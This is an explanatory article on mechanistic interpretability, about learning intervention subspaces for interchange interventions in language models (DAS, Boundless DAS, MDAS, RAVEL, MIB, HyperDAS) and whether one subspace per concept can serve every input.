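# Choosing an intervention subspace for each input when locating and editing concepts in neural networks

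## What is an intervention subspace, and how is a fixed one learned and scored?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to explain how a neural network arrives at its output by examining the network's internal parts. In many experiments, they change something inside the network partway through a run and observe the effect on the output. A running network represents its data as long lists of numbers, called vectors, and an intervention subspace is a small set of directions in one such vector. The researcher overwrites the vector along those directions and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged. If this changes the country that a language model names for a city, but nothing else the model outputs about that city, those directions are a good candidate for where the model represents the country.

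Most methods learn a fixed subspace for each concept, meaning they use the same subspace on every input. Some newer methods compute a new subspace for each input. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains a second neural network to do this. The newer methods make the same edit as fixed-subspace methods, use most of the same training signal and are evaluated with the same test scores.

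### The vector that gets edited

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of $d$ numbers at each token position. In Llama3-8B, the model that Sun and colleagues studied, $d$ is 4096. The vector starts as a stored embedding of the token. In each layer, an attention block adds information gathered from other positions, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a computation on this position's vector alone. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this computation as a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. The value of the residual stream at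 one layer and one position is a hidden state, written $h$ below.

The 4096 coordinates of the hidden state (loosely called neurons in this field) mostly don't correspond to single concepts, such as a city's country or its language. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and that a network can spread one concept over many neurons. Editing the whole hidden state avoids that problem, but the whole state contains everything the model has computed at that position, not just the concept of interest. A subspace is a compromise. Its directions don't have to line up with the neuron axes, so it can be narrow enough to pick out one concept while still involving all 4096 neurons. However, subspaces are harder to search for than neurons. A researcher can try the neurons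 one at a time, but there are infinitely many directions, so an optimisation procedure has to find the right ones.

### Swapping a value in from another prompt

A language model given the prompt "Vienna is in" continues with "Austria". Plausibly, the model first determines which country the city is in, represents that country somewhere in its hidden states, and then produces the country's name. If so, the represented country is a mediator, which is a link in the causal chain from the input to the output. To test this, a researcher has to change only the represented country and check whether the output changes to match.

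The standard test is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The researcher edits the model's run on a base prompt, here "Vienna is in", using a value from its run on a counterfactual prompt (some papers write "source"), here "I love Paris". The researcher first runs the model on "I love Paris" and stores the hidden state at "Paris" in some layer. The researcher then runs the model on "Vienna is in" and, at the same layer, replaces part of the hidden state at "nna", the last token of "Vienna", with the corresponding part of the stored state. The remaining layers run as usual. If the model now continues with "France", the replaced part had a causal effect on the country that the model names.

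"I love Paris" deliberately contains no question about countries, so the stored state cannot contain a partial answer to one. Whatever changes the output to "France" has to come from what the model computes about Paris without being asked which country it is in.

The survey by Mueller and colleagues lists other ways to pick a new value: setting the component to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its old value plus random noise. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) prefer a value from a second prompt because most conceivable interventions put the model into states that no input would produce, and behaviour in such states is weak evidence about normal behaviour. A value from a real second prompt is at least one that the component takes in practice. If the swap replaces only part of a vector, though, the full vector may still be one that no input would produce, since the new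 part and the old remainder may never occur together.

### The edit as a formula

Let $h$ be the hidden state under the base prompt and $h'$ the stored state under the counterfactual prompt. Describe the intervention subspace by a matrix $R$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, where each row is one direction. The number $k$ is the rank of the subspace. The rows are orthonormal: each has length 1 and any two are at right angles, which in symbols is $RR^\top = I$. The edit is

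$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R^\top (R h' - R h).$$

$Rh$ is a list of $k$ numbers, the coordinates of the base state along the chosen directions, and $Rh'$ is the same list for the counterfactual state. The difference $Rh' - Rh$ is how far the base state must move along each direction to match the counterfactual state. Multiplying by $R^\top$ turns those $k$ numbers into a vector of length $d$, which the researcher adds to $h$.

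For example, take $d = 3$, $h = (1, 2, 3)$ and $h' = (5, 6, 7)$, and let the subspace be spanned by the first two axes, so that the rows of $R$ are $e_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $e_2 = (0,1,0)$. Then $Rh = (1,2)$, $Rh' = (5,6)$, and the difference is $(4,4)$. In three dimensions this difference is $(4,4,0)$, and adding it to $h$ gives the edited state $(5,6,3)$. The first two coordinates come from the counterfactual prompt and the third comes from the base prompt.

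Orthonormality makes the same thing happen for directions that are not axes. Apply $R$ to the edited state:

$$R h_{\text{new}} = R h + R R^\top (R h' - R h) = R h'.$$

Inside the subspace, the edited state equals the counterfactual state. Outside it, the edit changes nothing. If a direction $u$ is at right angles to all the rows of $R$, then $Ru = 0$, so the added term contributes nothing along $u$ and $u^\top h_{\text{new}} = u^\top h$. Huang and colleagues use the equivalent form $h_{\text{new}} = (I - R^\top R)h + R^\top R h'$, where the first term is the part of $h$ outside the subspace and the second is the part of $h'$ inside it.

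The formula performs a swap only if the rows are orthonormal. For the two states in the example, suppose the rows are $e_1$ and $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which span the same plane but are not at right angles. The formula then gives $(9, 6, 3)$. The first coordinate is 9 instead of 5 because the rows overlap along the first axis and the edit counts that overlap twice. Rows with a length other than 1 cause a similar error.

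The edit depends only on the subspace that the rows of $R$ span, since any orthonormal set of rows for that subspace gives the same $R^\top R$. A single pair of prompts provides very little evidence about which subspace is right, because the edit uses only the part of the difference between the two states that lies in the subspace. In the example, the states differ by $(4,4,4)$, so the one-dimensional subspace along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ also produces $(5,6,3)$. The direction $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ produces no change, since both states have the same value along it. A fixed subspace is determined by requiring it to work for many pairs at once.

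The intervention leaves the base state unchanged when $k = 0$ and replaces it entirely when $k = d$. Full replacement, called whole-state patching, involves no learning and serves as a reference point for methods that learn a subspace.

### Learning one subspace by gradient descent

Before 2023, researchers who wanted to match a concept to part of a network mostly searched over groups of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaced that search with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions in activation space. The paper's motivating example is a very small network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both inputs. The network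 adds the two neurons' values, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive.

Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the counterfactual input is (1, 1). If the first neuron stood for the first input, copying its value from the counterfactual run into the base run should turn the output to "true". The copied neuron is 0.60 and the untouched one is 0.94, so the total is −0.26 and the output stays "false". Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees before the swap makes its coordinates the two inputs themselves. Swapping the first coordinate and undoing the rotation then gives a total of 0.08, and the output is "true". The network does represent its inputs separately, but in a basis other than the neurons, so a researcher who tried only the neuron swap would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

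DAS learns such a rotation from data. It starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows, stated precisely enough to run. In the running example, the hypothesized algorithm looks up the city's country and outputs it. Setting the country to its value for "I love Paris" makes the algorithm output "France", so "France" is the counterfactual label.

1. The researcher picks a layer, a token position and a rank $k$ by hand. For cities the usual position is the last token of the name, which is "nna" in "Vienna".
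2. The model runs on "I love Paris", and the researcher stores $h'$ at "Paris".
3. The model runs on "Vienna is in" as far as the chosen layer. The edit, with the current $R$, replaces $h$ at "nna" by $h_{\text{new}}$.
4. The remaining layers run on the edited state and produce a probability $p$ for "France".
5. The loss is the cross-entropy on the counterfactual label, $-\log p$, which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of "France" and large when it still favours "Austria".
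6. The gradient of the loss flows back through the remaining layers to $R$, and the optimiser adjusts $R$. The model's own weights stay frozen.

The procedure repeats over many pairs of prompts, and the same $R$ has to work for all of them. The original version trains a full $d \times d$ rotation, which has about 16.8 million entries when $d = 4096$, and swaps the first $k$ rotated coordinates. Huang and colleagues train only the $k$ rows used in the swap, or 524,288 entries at $k = 128$. They report that training at that rank takes about 50 seconds per thousand examples on a single graphics card. Both versions use a parameterisation that keeps the directions orthonormal throughout training.

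Because the model is frozen, training cannot store a new fact about Vienna in the weights. The optimiser can only choose which directions to swap. Researchers disagree about whether that choice alone can produce the right output for the wrong reasons, and they disagree more sharply when a network picks the directions. DAS also assumes that each variable of the algorithm occupies a linear subspace of the hidden state and that separate variables occupy orthogonal subspaces, as Laird (2024) explains in *Distributed Alignment Search*, an introduction to the method. If a model represents countries nonlinearly, no $R$ will swap them cleanly.

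### Learning the rank as well

DAS leaves the choice of $k$ to the researcher, and with a hidden state of 1024 dimensions there are 1024 ranks to try. In practice people try a handful, and may miss the right one. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this search with a version they call Boundless DAS. It rotates the whole hidden state, as the original DAS does, and then gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 for how much of the counterfactual value to let in. For coordinate number $i$ the weight is

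$$m_i = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{i - a}{\beta}\right)\cdot \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{b - i}{\beta}\right),$$

where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, $a$ and $b$ are the lower and upper boundaries of the block of coordinates belonging to the concept, and $\beta$ is a temperature. The boundaries are trainable numbers, so gradient descent can widen or narrow the block.

Suppose the block runs from coordinate 0 to 100. At $\beta = 10$, coordinate 90 gets a weight of about 0.73 and coordinate 110 about 0.27, so a small shift in the boundary changes the loss smoothly and gives a useful gradient. At $\beta = 1$, the two weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. Wu and colleagues lower the temperature $\beta$ gradually during training. For the final test, they round every weight to 0 or 1, which restores an exact swap on a subspace of definite rank.

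Boundless DAS learns the rank (number of dimensions) of the subspace for a concept. Once training ends, it uses the same rank and directions on every prompt. One test used Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a task in which it should answer "yes" only if a price falls between two bounds. The learned subspaces fitted an algorithm that checks the price against each bound separately, but they fitted much less well with one that measures the price's distance from the midpoint of the range.

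### RAVEL: changing one attribute and sparing the others

The DAS loss rewards a subspace for changing the model's answer from "Austria" to "France", but does not penalize it for also replacing every other fact about Vienna with the corresponding fact about Paris. Copying the whole state may do this. A test of whether a subspace isolates a concept therefore needs questions about the fact that should change and about the facts that should stay the same. Huang and colleagues built the RAVEL benchmark around these two kinds of question.

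For a subspace that is supposed to hold a city's country, a Cause test uses a base prompt about the country, "Vienna is in", and the counterfactual prompt "I love Paris". The edit passes if the output becomes "France". An Iso (isolation) test keeps the same subspace and counterfactual prompt but uses a base prompt about a different attribute, "People in Vienna speak". The edit passes if the output is still "German" and fails if it becomes "French". With this pair of cities, a base prompt about the continent couldn't show whether the edit had changed that attribute too, because both cities are in Europe.

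The Cause score is the share of Cause tests passed. The Iso score is the share of Iso tests passed, averaged over all the other attributes of the entity. The Disentangle score is the mean of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

RAVEL has five types of entity, with 23 attributes between them:

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | country, language, latitude, longitude, timezone, continent |
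| Nobel laureate | 928 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
| Physical object | 563 | biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

Some counterfactual prompts query an attribute, and others are Wikipedia sentences that only mention the entity. Before testing a model, Huang and colleagues keep mainly the entities and prompt templates on which it answers accurately, because a failed swap means little if the model never had the fact. They then test on data held out from training, using new entities in the Entity split and new prompt templates in the Context split. A subspace that works only for the cities it was fitted to will do badly on the Entity split.

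Whole-state patching shows why both scores are needed. Replacing the entire state at "nna" with the state at "Paris" transfers the country but also the language, so "People in Vienna speak" ends in "French". Better transfer therefore lowers the Iso score. A patch that carried over every attribute perfectly would score 100 on Cause and close to 0 on Iso, for a Disentangle score of about 50. An edit with no effect would get about the same total, with Iso near 100 and Cause near 0. A method can therefore score about 50 without having located anything. On Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues measured 40.5 for whole-state patching on the Entity split and 39.5 on the Context split. Both scores are lower than that of an edit with no effect, because whole-state patching changes the other attributes and does not reliably transfer the intended one.

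Raising the rank $k$ generally raises Cause and lowers Iso, because a larger subspace captures more of the concept and more of its neighbours.

### Adding isolation to the training

If the test has two halves, the training can have them too. Multi-task DAS (MDAS), which Huang and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark, keeps the DAS loss and adds a second kind of example. For a country subspace, the optimiser sees "Vienna is in" with the label "France", as before, and it also sees "People in Vienna speak" with the label "German", under the same edit and the same $R$. Writing $A$ for the target attribute and averaging over the others, the loss is

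$$L = L_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \text{average of } L_{\text{Iso}}(A^*) \text{ over all } A^* \neq A,$$

where every term is a cross-entropy and only the labels differ. A direction that carries both country and language now lowers one term and raises another.

On unseen cities, intervening on plain DAS's country subspace had a Cause score of 83.8 but an Iso score of only 30.1, because it usually changed other attributes along with the country. MDAS scored 65.6 and 82.7, so it changed the country less reliably but was far better at leaving other attributes unchanged. Averaged over all entity types, the Disentangle score rose from 56.5 with DAS to 60.1 with MDAS on the Entity split, and from 57.3 to 65.6 on the Context split.

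Some attributes were still hard to separate. Country and language were among the hardest pairs, as were latitude and longitude, and all five supervised methods in the comparison had trouble with these pairs. The Vienna example is therefore a difficult test. Llama2-7B may have no subspace that separates country from language, in which case no fixed $R$ could score perfectly on both tests. It is also possible that a suitable subspace exists but the methods fail to find it, or that each city has a different one. We cannot tell from the scores alone which of these is true.

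### Interchange intervention accuracy and the MIB benchmark

Cause and Iso are made for attributes of entities. A more general score applies whenever there is an explicit algorithm to compare the network with. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the hypothesised algorithm predicts. For each pair of prompts, the researcher performs the swap twice: once in the algorithm, by setting its variable to the value from the counterfactual prompt, and once in the network, by swapping the matching subspace. The pair counts as a success if the two outputs agree. With $N$ pairs,

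$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with matching outputs}}{N}.$$

An IIA of 100% means that, on every tested pair, intervening on the subspace makes the network give the same output as the algorithm does under the matching intervention on its variable. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% with DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%.

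Lower IIA values need a baseline because, when the only outputs are "yes" and "no", a meaningless swap will agree with the algorithm about half the time. Wu and colleagues compared each result with the IIA of a random rotation, which was about 50% for some of their hypothesised algorithms and about 60% for others. A subspace with no causal role will also look accurate if the output shouldn't change for most of the input pairs.

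Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) partly to settle such choices for everyone. It has two tracks. The circuit localization track measures how well a method finds the components and connections that a model needs for a task. The causal variable localization track, the one that concerns subspaces, measures how well a method finds the part of a hidden state that plays the role of a named variable.

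An entry in that track consists of an alignment map and a choice of coordinates. The alignment map, or featurizer, is an invertible function that turns the hidden state into new coordinates. The benchmark swaps the chosen coordinates and inverts the map to get a hidden state back. In DAS the map is a rotation. The framework also allows bare neurons, sparse autoencoders (networks that represent a hidden state with a few active features from a very large dictionary) and non-linear maps, so different methods can be compared on the same pairs.

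One of the tasks is two-digit addition, for which the hypothesised algorithm has a variable for the carried 1. The base prompt, "17+25=", has a carry because its ones digits add up to 12, while the counterfactual prompt, "30+47=", has none. Setting the carry to its counterfactual value makes the algorithm output 32 instead of 42, so if a subspace holds the carry, the same intervention on that subspace should make the model output 32 as well. The other tasks cover multiple-choice questions, sentences in which the model has to name the right one of two people, and the country, continent and language attributes of cities from RAVEL. The benchmark uses IIA to score every task except the sentences about people, for which it measures the error in predicted output scores.

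For the city attributes, Mueller and colleagues balance the prompts so that half the swaps should change the output and half should not. This makes IIA work much like the Disentangle score, and whole-state patching fails for the same reason, with averages between 45% and 53%. Of the methods they ran, DAS did best across the whole track. The benchmark's public leaderboard uses a private test set so that later methods cannot be tuned to the answers.

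### What can depend on the input

A slightly more general form of the edit shows what is open to adjustment:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\, R^\top (z - R h).$$

Setting $z = Rh'$ and $\alpha = 1$ recovers the exact swap. Four things in this edit could vary between inputs.

- The subspace, given by $R$.
- The token position, which determines where $h$ comes from in the base prompt and where $h'$ comes from in the counterfactual prompt.
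- The value written in, $z$. It could also be an average over many prompts, or the output of another network.
- The strength, $\alpha$. In the three-dimensional example, $\alpha = 0.5$ moves the state halfway, to $(3, 4, 3)$. The soft weights of Boundless DAS act as partial strengths of this sort, one per coordinate, until the final rounding.

DAS and MDAS use the same subspace and strength for every input, but the value they write in and the position where they write it can change. The value comes from the counterfactual prompt, so it differs between Paris and Tokyo. The position follows a rule the researcher sets beforehand, such as choosing the last token of the city's name, which can fall anywhere in a sentence. MIB allows entries to locate the position separately for each prompt, because the token for the correct answer in a multiple-choice question shifts with the question's length.

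A subspace can depend on two kinds of input: the named concept and the particular example the network is processing. Every method here varies $R$ with the concept. DAS, for example, trains and stores one matrix for "country" and another for "language". A selector, meaning the part of a method that computes which subspace to use, could instead take the words "the country a city is in" and output the matrix directly. One network would then replace all the stored matrices, which may use fewer resources and may work for new concepts. But a selector that takes only the description as input returns the same subspace for Vienna as for Lagos, so the subspace is still fixed within the concept of country.

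The subspace can instead depend on the particular prompt. A selector that reads the two prompts, or the hidden states they produce, can return one country subspace for Vienna and a different one for Lagos. This is the stronger claim about the model, since it allows the same concept to lie in different directions for different inputs. It also gives the selector more information, including the question in the base prompt, which reveals which test is being run. "Vienna is in" calls for a change, while "People in Vienna speak" calls for none. The selector could therefore pass both tests by editing in the first case and doing nothing in the second, without separating the country from the language. Sun and colleagues hide the queried attribute in the base prompt from their network for this reason. To find out which kind of dependence a trained selector has, one can hold the concept description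 constant, vary the prompts, and measure how much the subspace spanned by $R$ changes.

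## Why might one subspace not serve every input?

A fixed subspace for "country" works only if the model represents Vienna's country and Lagos's country along the same few directions. Researchers usually expect this because of the linear representation hypothesis, which *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes as the idea that many concepts, such as sentiment or grammatical number, correspond to approximately linear directions in the residual stream at a given layer. If the hypothesis holds, a researcher can find a concept's directions once and reuse them on every prompt.

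A fixed subspace still allows different edits for different inputs. The edit adds the vector $R^\top(Rh' - Rh)$, which differs for every pair of prompts. At rank 1 only the vector's length and sign can change, but at rank 128 it can point anywhere in a 128-dimensional space. So two inputs can need edits in different directions and still share a subspace. Sharing becomes a problem when the directions needed for many inputs together take up so much of the hidden state that overwriting them all damages other information.

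### Reasons to expect variation

Tokenization may be one reason, though this is a conjecture. "Paris" is a single token, whereas "Vienna" is split across several. The model can start looking up facts about Paris from its embedding, but it has to combine tokens before it can recognise Vienna. At a given layer, the state at "Paris" may therefore be at a later stage of this process than the state at "nna", and the two stages may use different directions. There is better evidence for a problem with position. Sun and colleagues point out that researchers widely assume that information about an entity sits at its last token, which is false for some entities. A swap at the wrong token fails whatever $R$ is, so an error in position can be mistaken for an error in the subspace.

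The model might also represent the same relation differently in different domains. For example, nothing in training forces it to use the same directions to represent that Tokyo belongs to Japan and that a dolphin belongs to the mammals.

A third possibility is that the encoding is curved. Suppose a model places the seasons on a circle, with winter at $(1,0)$, spring at $(0,1)$, summer at $(-1,0)$ and autumn at $(0,-1)$. The step from winter to spring is $(-1,1)$, and the step from spring to summer is $(-1,-1)$, at right angles to the first. A rank-1 swap along the first axis, with winter as the base and spring as the counterfactual, gives $(0,0)$, the centre of the circle, which represents no season. A rank-2 swap works for every pair. A fixed subspace can therefore handle a curve that stays within a few dimensions, but it needs many dimensions if the curve winds through many.

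The same point has a general form. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) writes a linear edit as a change of basis by a rotation, the kind of alignment map that DAS uses. The rotation is the same everywhere, so shifting one coordinate always moves the state in the same direction. Now replace the rotation with a curved invertible map $f$. Shifting coordinate $i$ by a small amount $\alpha$ moves the state by approximately

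$$\alpha\, J_f(h)^{-1} e_i,$$

where $J_f(h)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $h$ and $e_i$ is the $i$-th axis. This direction depends on $h$. In the example of the seasons the coordinate would be the angle, and a one-degree step points a different way at each season. Edits that follow a curved surface, or manifold, make use of this.

### Where fixed subspaces and directions fail

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for the inputs on which an intervention succeeds. They trained an MDAS subspace for a city's language at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the city's name. Base and counterfactual prompts shared a template, as in "People in San Francisco speak" and "People in Paris speak". On held-out data, the subspace reached an IIA of only 14.3%.

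To see which inputs the swap worked for, they ran it between every pair of test inputs in both directions. They linked two inputs if both swaps gave the predicted answer, which happened for about 10% of pairs. They then searched for groups in which at least 98% of pairs were linked, and found one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities. The remaining cities formed a mixed group in which swaps rarely worked.

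Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS kept language apart from other attributes only by collapsing it into a few coarse clusters. The groups also fit a simpler explanation, that the edit was too weak to change the language. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city into another shouldn't change the answer, so an edit that did nothing would pass every test within a language and fail every test across languages, producing the same kind of groups. The results therefore don't establish that the subspace works for English and Spanish but fails elsewhere. Li and colleagues did not test whether a separate subspace for each language would do better.

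Their experiment on lists avoids this problem because swaps within the successful group do change the answer. The prompt contains ten sentences like "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled a particular container. The hypothesis is that the model represents the position of the relevant sentence and uses it to retrieve the name. Li and colleagues swapped the whole hidden state at the final token in layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The swaps worked mainly when the question concerned one of the first three sentences or the last one, and mostly failed for the six in between. A badly chosen subspace can't explain these failures, because the swaps replaced the whole state. More likely, the model finds the middle sentences in some other way, and the hypothesis needs to vary between inputs.

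A toy experiment in the same paper shows how an incomplete hypothesis can be mistaken for a subspace that varies by input. Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to compute "(A and B) or C", and DAS found a one-dimensional subspace for the output with an IIA of about 0.78. It worked mainly on inputs where "A and B" was false, because the output then equals C and the subspace was tracking C. A selector might hide this mistake by choosing the direction for C on some inputs and the direction for "A and B" on others.

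There is more direct evidence for variation between domains. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied parent-child relations among locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They estimated a linear map from a child's hidden state at one layer, such as that of "Paris", to the hidden state of its parent, "France", at a later layer. A low-rank inverse of the map gave a direction for each parent in the child's space. To edit Paris, they subtracted the France direction and added the Germany direction at the last token of the name in every layer. They counted the edit as successful if Germany became more probable than France.

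They compared one map for everything with separate maps by domain, by level of the hierarchy, or by both. The table gives the share of successful edits, averaged over the five domains.

| Maps | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 53% | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| One per level | 53% | 38% | 49% | 31% |
| One per domain | 55% | 51% | 50% | 35% |
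| One per domain and level | 57% | 56% | 47% | 35% |

Separate maps for each domain helped a lot on Llama 3.1 8B and very little on the other three models. Some of the gain may come from how Sakata and colleagues estimated the maps. Each map used at most eight examples, so the single global map had fewer than two per domain on average.

A harsher test was to estimate the map on one domain and use it on another. On Llama 3.1 8B, the map still identified the right parent fairly often, but edits succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. The subspaces also overlapped less across domains than within them. This is decent evidence that the directions that affect the output depend on the domain, even when directions from another domain can identify the parent.

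Sakata and colleagues also measured side effects by applying each edit to an unintended input. For example, an edit from France to Germany might be applied to a city in a third country that the model had placed correctly. On Llama 3.1 8B, these edits succeeded on 56% of the intended inputs and spoiled 21% of the correct answers on unintended ones. Edits along directions from a linear classifier succeeded 35% of the time and spoiled 19% of correct answers, while edits along directions from simple averages succeeded 16% of the time and spoiled 6%.

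Variation between domains, even if real, doesn't require a new subspace for every prompt. A researcher who knows that the prompt is about a city can load the matrix for cities, and RAVEL's fixed-subspace methods already treat each entity type separately. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) comes closer to showing variation between individual inputs. It measures the effect of an edit in each context and finds that the directions promoting a concept vary substantially, so a direction that suits one context can fit another badly. However, these are single directions, and a subspace of modest rank might contain all of them.

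### Where one subspace covers many inputs

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found a case in which one subspace does serve every input. A mental space is a context that a text sets up alongside reality, such as a painting, a belief or a hypothetical. A typical prompt describes a cup as blue in reality and green in a painting, then mentions the cup again. They used DAS to find a subspace that controls which of the two colours the model gives. On Qwen2.5-3B, a learned subspace of rank 1 switched the answer to the painted colour in 88% of held-out cases, rank 2 in 97% and rank 4 in all of them. A random direction switched it in 58%, so the learned subspace's advantage is smaller than the raw figures suggest. On two other models, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, rank 1 was enough for full control.

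They then trained a rank-8 subspace on one kind of context and applied it unchanged to the others. On Qwen it switched the answer in 81% to 85% of cases, compared with 100% on the kind it was trained for. Random subspaces of the same rank switched it in 28% to 38%. On a scale where 0 is the random result and 1 is full control, transfer averaged between 0.71 and 0.89 on the three models. A rank-4 subspace did about as well.

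No single direction would serve all ten kinds of alternative context that Steele and colleagues studied, but a small fixed subspace nearly does. They computed the average difference between reality and each kind of context. The ten resulting directions had an effective rank of 4 to 5, with one shared component accounting for about 40% of the variance.

However, Steele and colleagues used only short template prompts about four colours, and they say that their results fall short of the full separation RAVEL requires. Another of their experiments suggests that the right subspace can depend on the question. They added a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. On Qwen, a subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time and never changed the recipient. A subspace trained to change the recipient did so every time, but it also changed the reported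 colour in 32% of cases. The separation was less clean on Falcon3, where the colour subspace also changed the recipient 49% of the time. One subspace for "the colour of the cup" may therefore fail when the question changes, even if the cup and its colour stay the same.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, computed a separate direction for every input. They worked with nine models that forecast time series, and with properties of a series such as its slope or its frequency of oscillation. For input $i$, let $\Delta y_i$ be the change that the forecast should show if, say, the slope were steeper. The edit is the vector

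$$v_i = \arg\min_v \|J_i v - \Delta y_i\|^2 + \lambda\|v\|^2.$$

Here $J_i$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the forecast's response to a small change in the hidden state, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large edits. Yang and colleagues scored the edits by their gain, which is 1 if the forecast moves by the right amount in the right direction and 0 if it doesn't move in that direction at all. The median gain over 63 combinations of model and property was 1.00.

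Yang and colleagues next collected the edits for 16,384 inputs, found the $k$ directions that best summarise them, and projected the edits for new inputs onto the space spanned by these directions. A median rank of 16 preserved 90% of the gain, in states with between 1,536 and 196,608 dimensions. In a control that shuffled the targets, so that each input had another input's forecast change, the median rank was again 16, and the two versions tied in 51 of the 63 combinations. The low rank is therefore not strong evidence for a compact subspace for slope or frequency.

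One possible explanation comes from the formula, whose solution is always a combination of the rows of $J_i$. This matrix has only 16 rows, one for each forecast time step. If the Jacobians are similar across inputs, every edit will lie close to the same 16-dimensional space, whatever the target. The shared subspace would then describe which changes the rest of the network responds to, and would be only weak evidence of where the model represents the slope.

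Within that subspace, the direction needed varies with the input, and the hidden state partly predicts it. Yang and colleagues fitted a linear readout from the unedited state to the coordinates of the edit. The predicted edits had a median gain of 0.58, against 0.23 for a single fixed direction, and a larger gain in 56 of the 63 combinations. The fixed direction had an advantage because it was the average of the test inputs' own edits, rescaled to the right length for each input. However, the comparison is with one direction, not with a swap of all the coordinates in a fixed subspace.

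The models also probably do not use these directions when run without edits. When Yang and colleagues changed the slope or frequency of the input series, the hidden state moved almost at right angles to the computed edits, with a median cosine of 0.028.

Other work finds a shared subspace that covers only part of a concept. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), a model infers which language to translate into from examples such as "water → eau". Patching one subspace with 92 of the 4096 dimensions recovered 40.5% of the effect. The paper suggests that lexical and decoding factors outside the subspace contribute to the rest. A shared subspace could also miss part of the effect if the relevant directions vary from prompt to prompt.

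All of these methods start from a concept or a target output, whereas *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) learns fixed subspaces without labels. Its method, neighbor distance minimization, applies one rotation to all the hidden states at a layer and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks. It adjusts the rotation to bring each state close to its nearest neighbour within each block. The idea is that states bunch together in a block holding one variable, such as the previous token, because the block contains only one value at a time, but spread out in a block that mixes two variables, because it contains all their combinations. During training, the method merges blocks that remain strongly dependent on each other.

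Huang and Hahn tested the blocks on GPT-2 Small in five cases where earlier research had worked out what information the model uses. They patched one block at a time and measured how concentrated the effects were, on a scale from 0 for an even spread to nearly 1 for a single block. The method averaged 0.71, and the best baseline, which clusters features from sparse autoencoders, averaged 0.56. They regard anything above 0.6 as satisfactory. However, the baseline had more concentrated raw effects in two of the five cases.

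Huang and Hahn also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts that contradict what it learned in training, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature". Of the model's 1536 dimensions, a block of 256 affected its recall of the true prize but not its copying from the prompt, while a block of 64 affected copying but not recall. The same partition served every prompt, so much of the model's information does stay in fixed subspaces. However, they report that a block's meaning, though usually consistent, can change when a certain pattern appears in the text or a certain mechanism is active.

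### What a larger subspace costs

If different inputs use different directions, we can always make a fixed subspace large enough to contain them all. But for each input, the swap then also overwrites directions that only other inputs use.

A model might represent a European city's country on axis 1 and its language on axis 2, but an African city's language on axis 1 and its country on axis 2. We want to use Paris to change Vienna's country from Austria to France while keeping its language as German, and use Dakar to change Lagos's country from Nigeria to Senegal while keeping its language as English.

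| Subspace | Vienna: country changes | Vienna: language stays | Lagos: country changes | Lagos: language stays | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis 1 for both | yes | yes | no | no | 50 |
| Axis 2 for both | no | no | yes | yes | 50 |
| Axes 1 and 2 for both | yes | no | yes | no | 50 |
| Axis 1 for Vienna, axis 2 for Lagos | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100 |

Swapping whole axes in a fixed subspace of this plane scores at most 50, while using a rank-1 subspace chosen for each input scores 100. This result depends on axis 2 holding something else for Vienna. If axis 2 held nothing for Vienna, the rank-2 subspace would also score 100, and there would be no reason to choose a subspace for each input.

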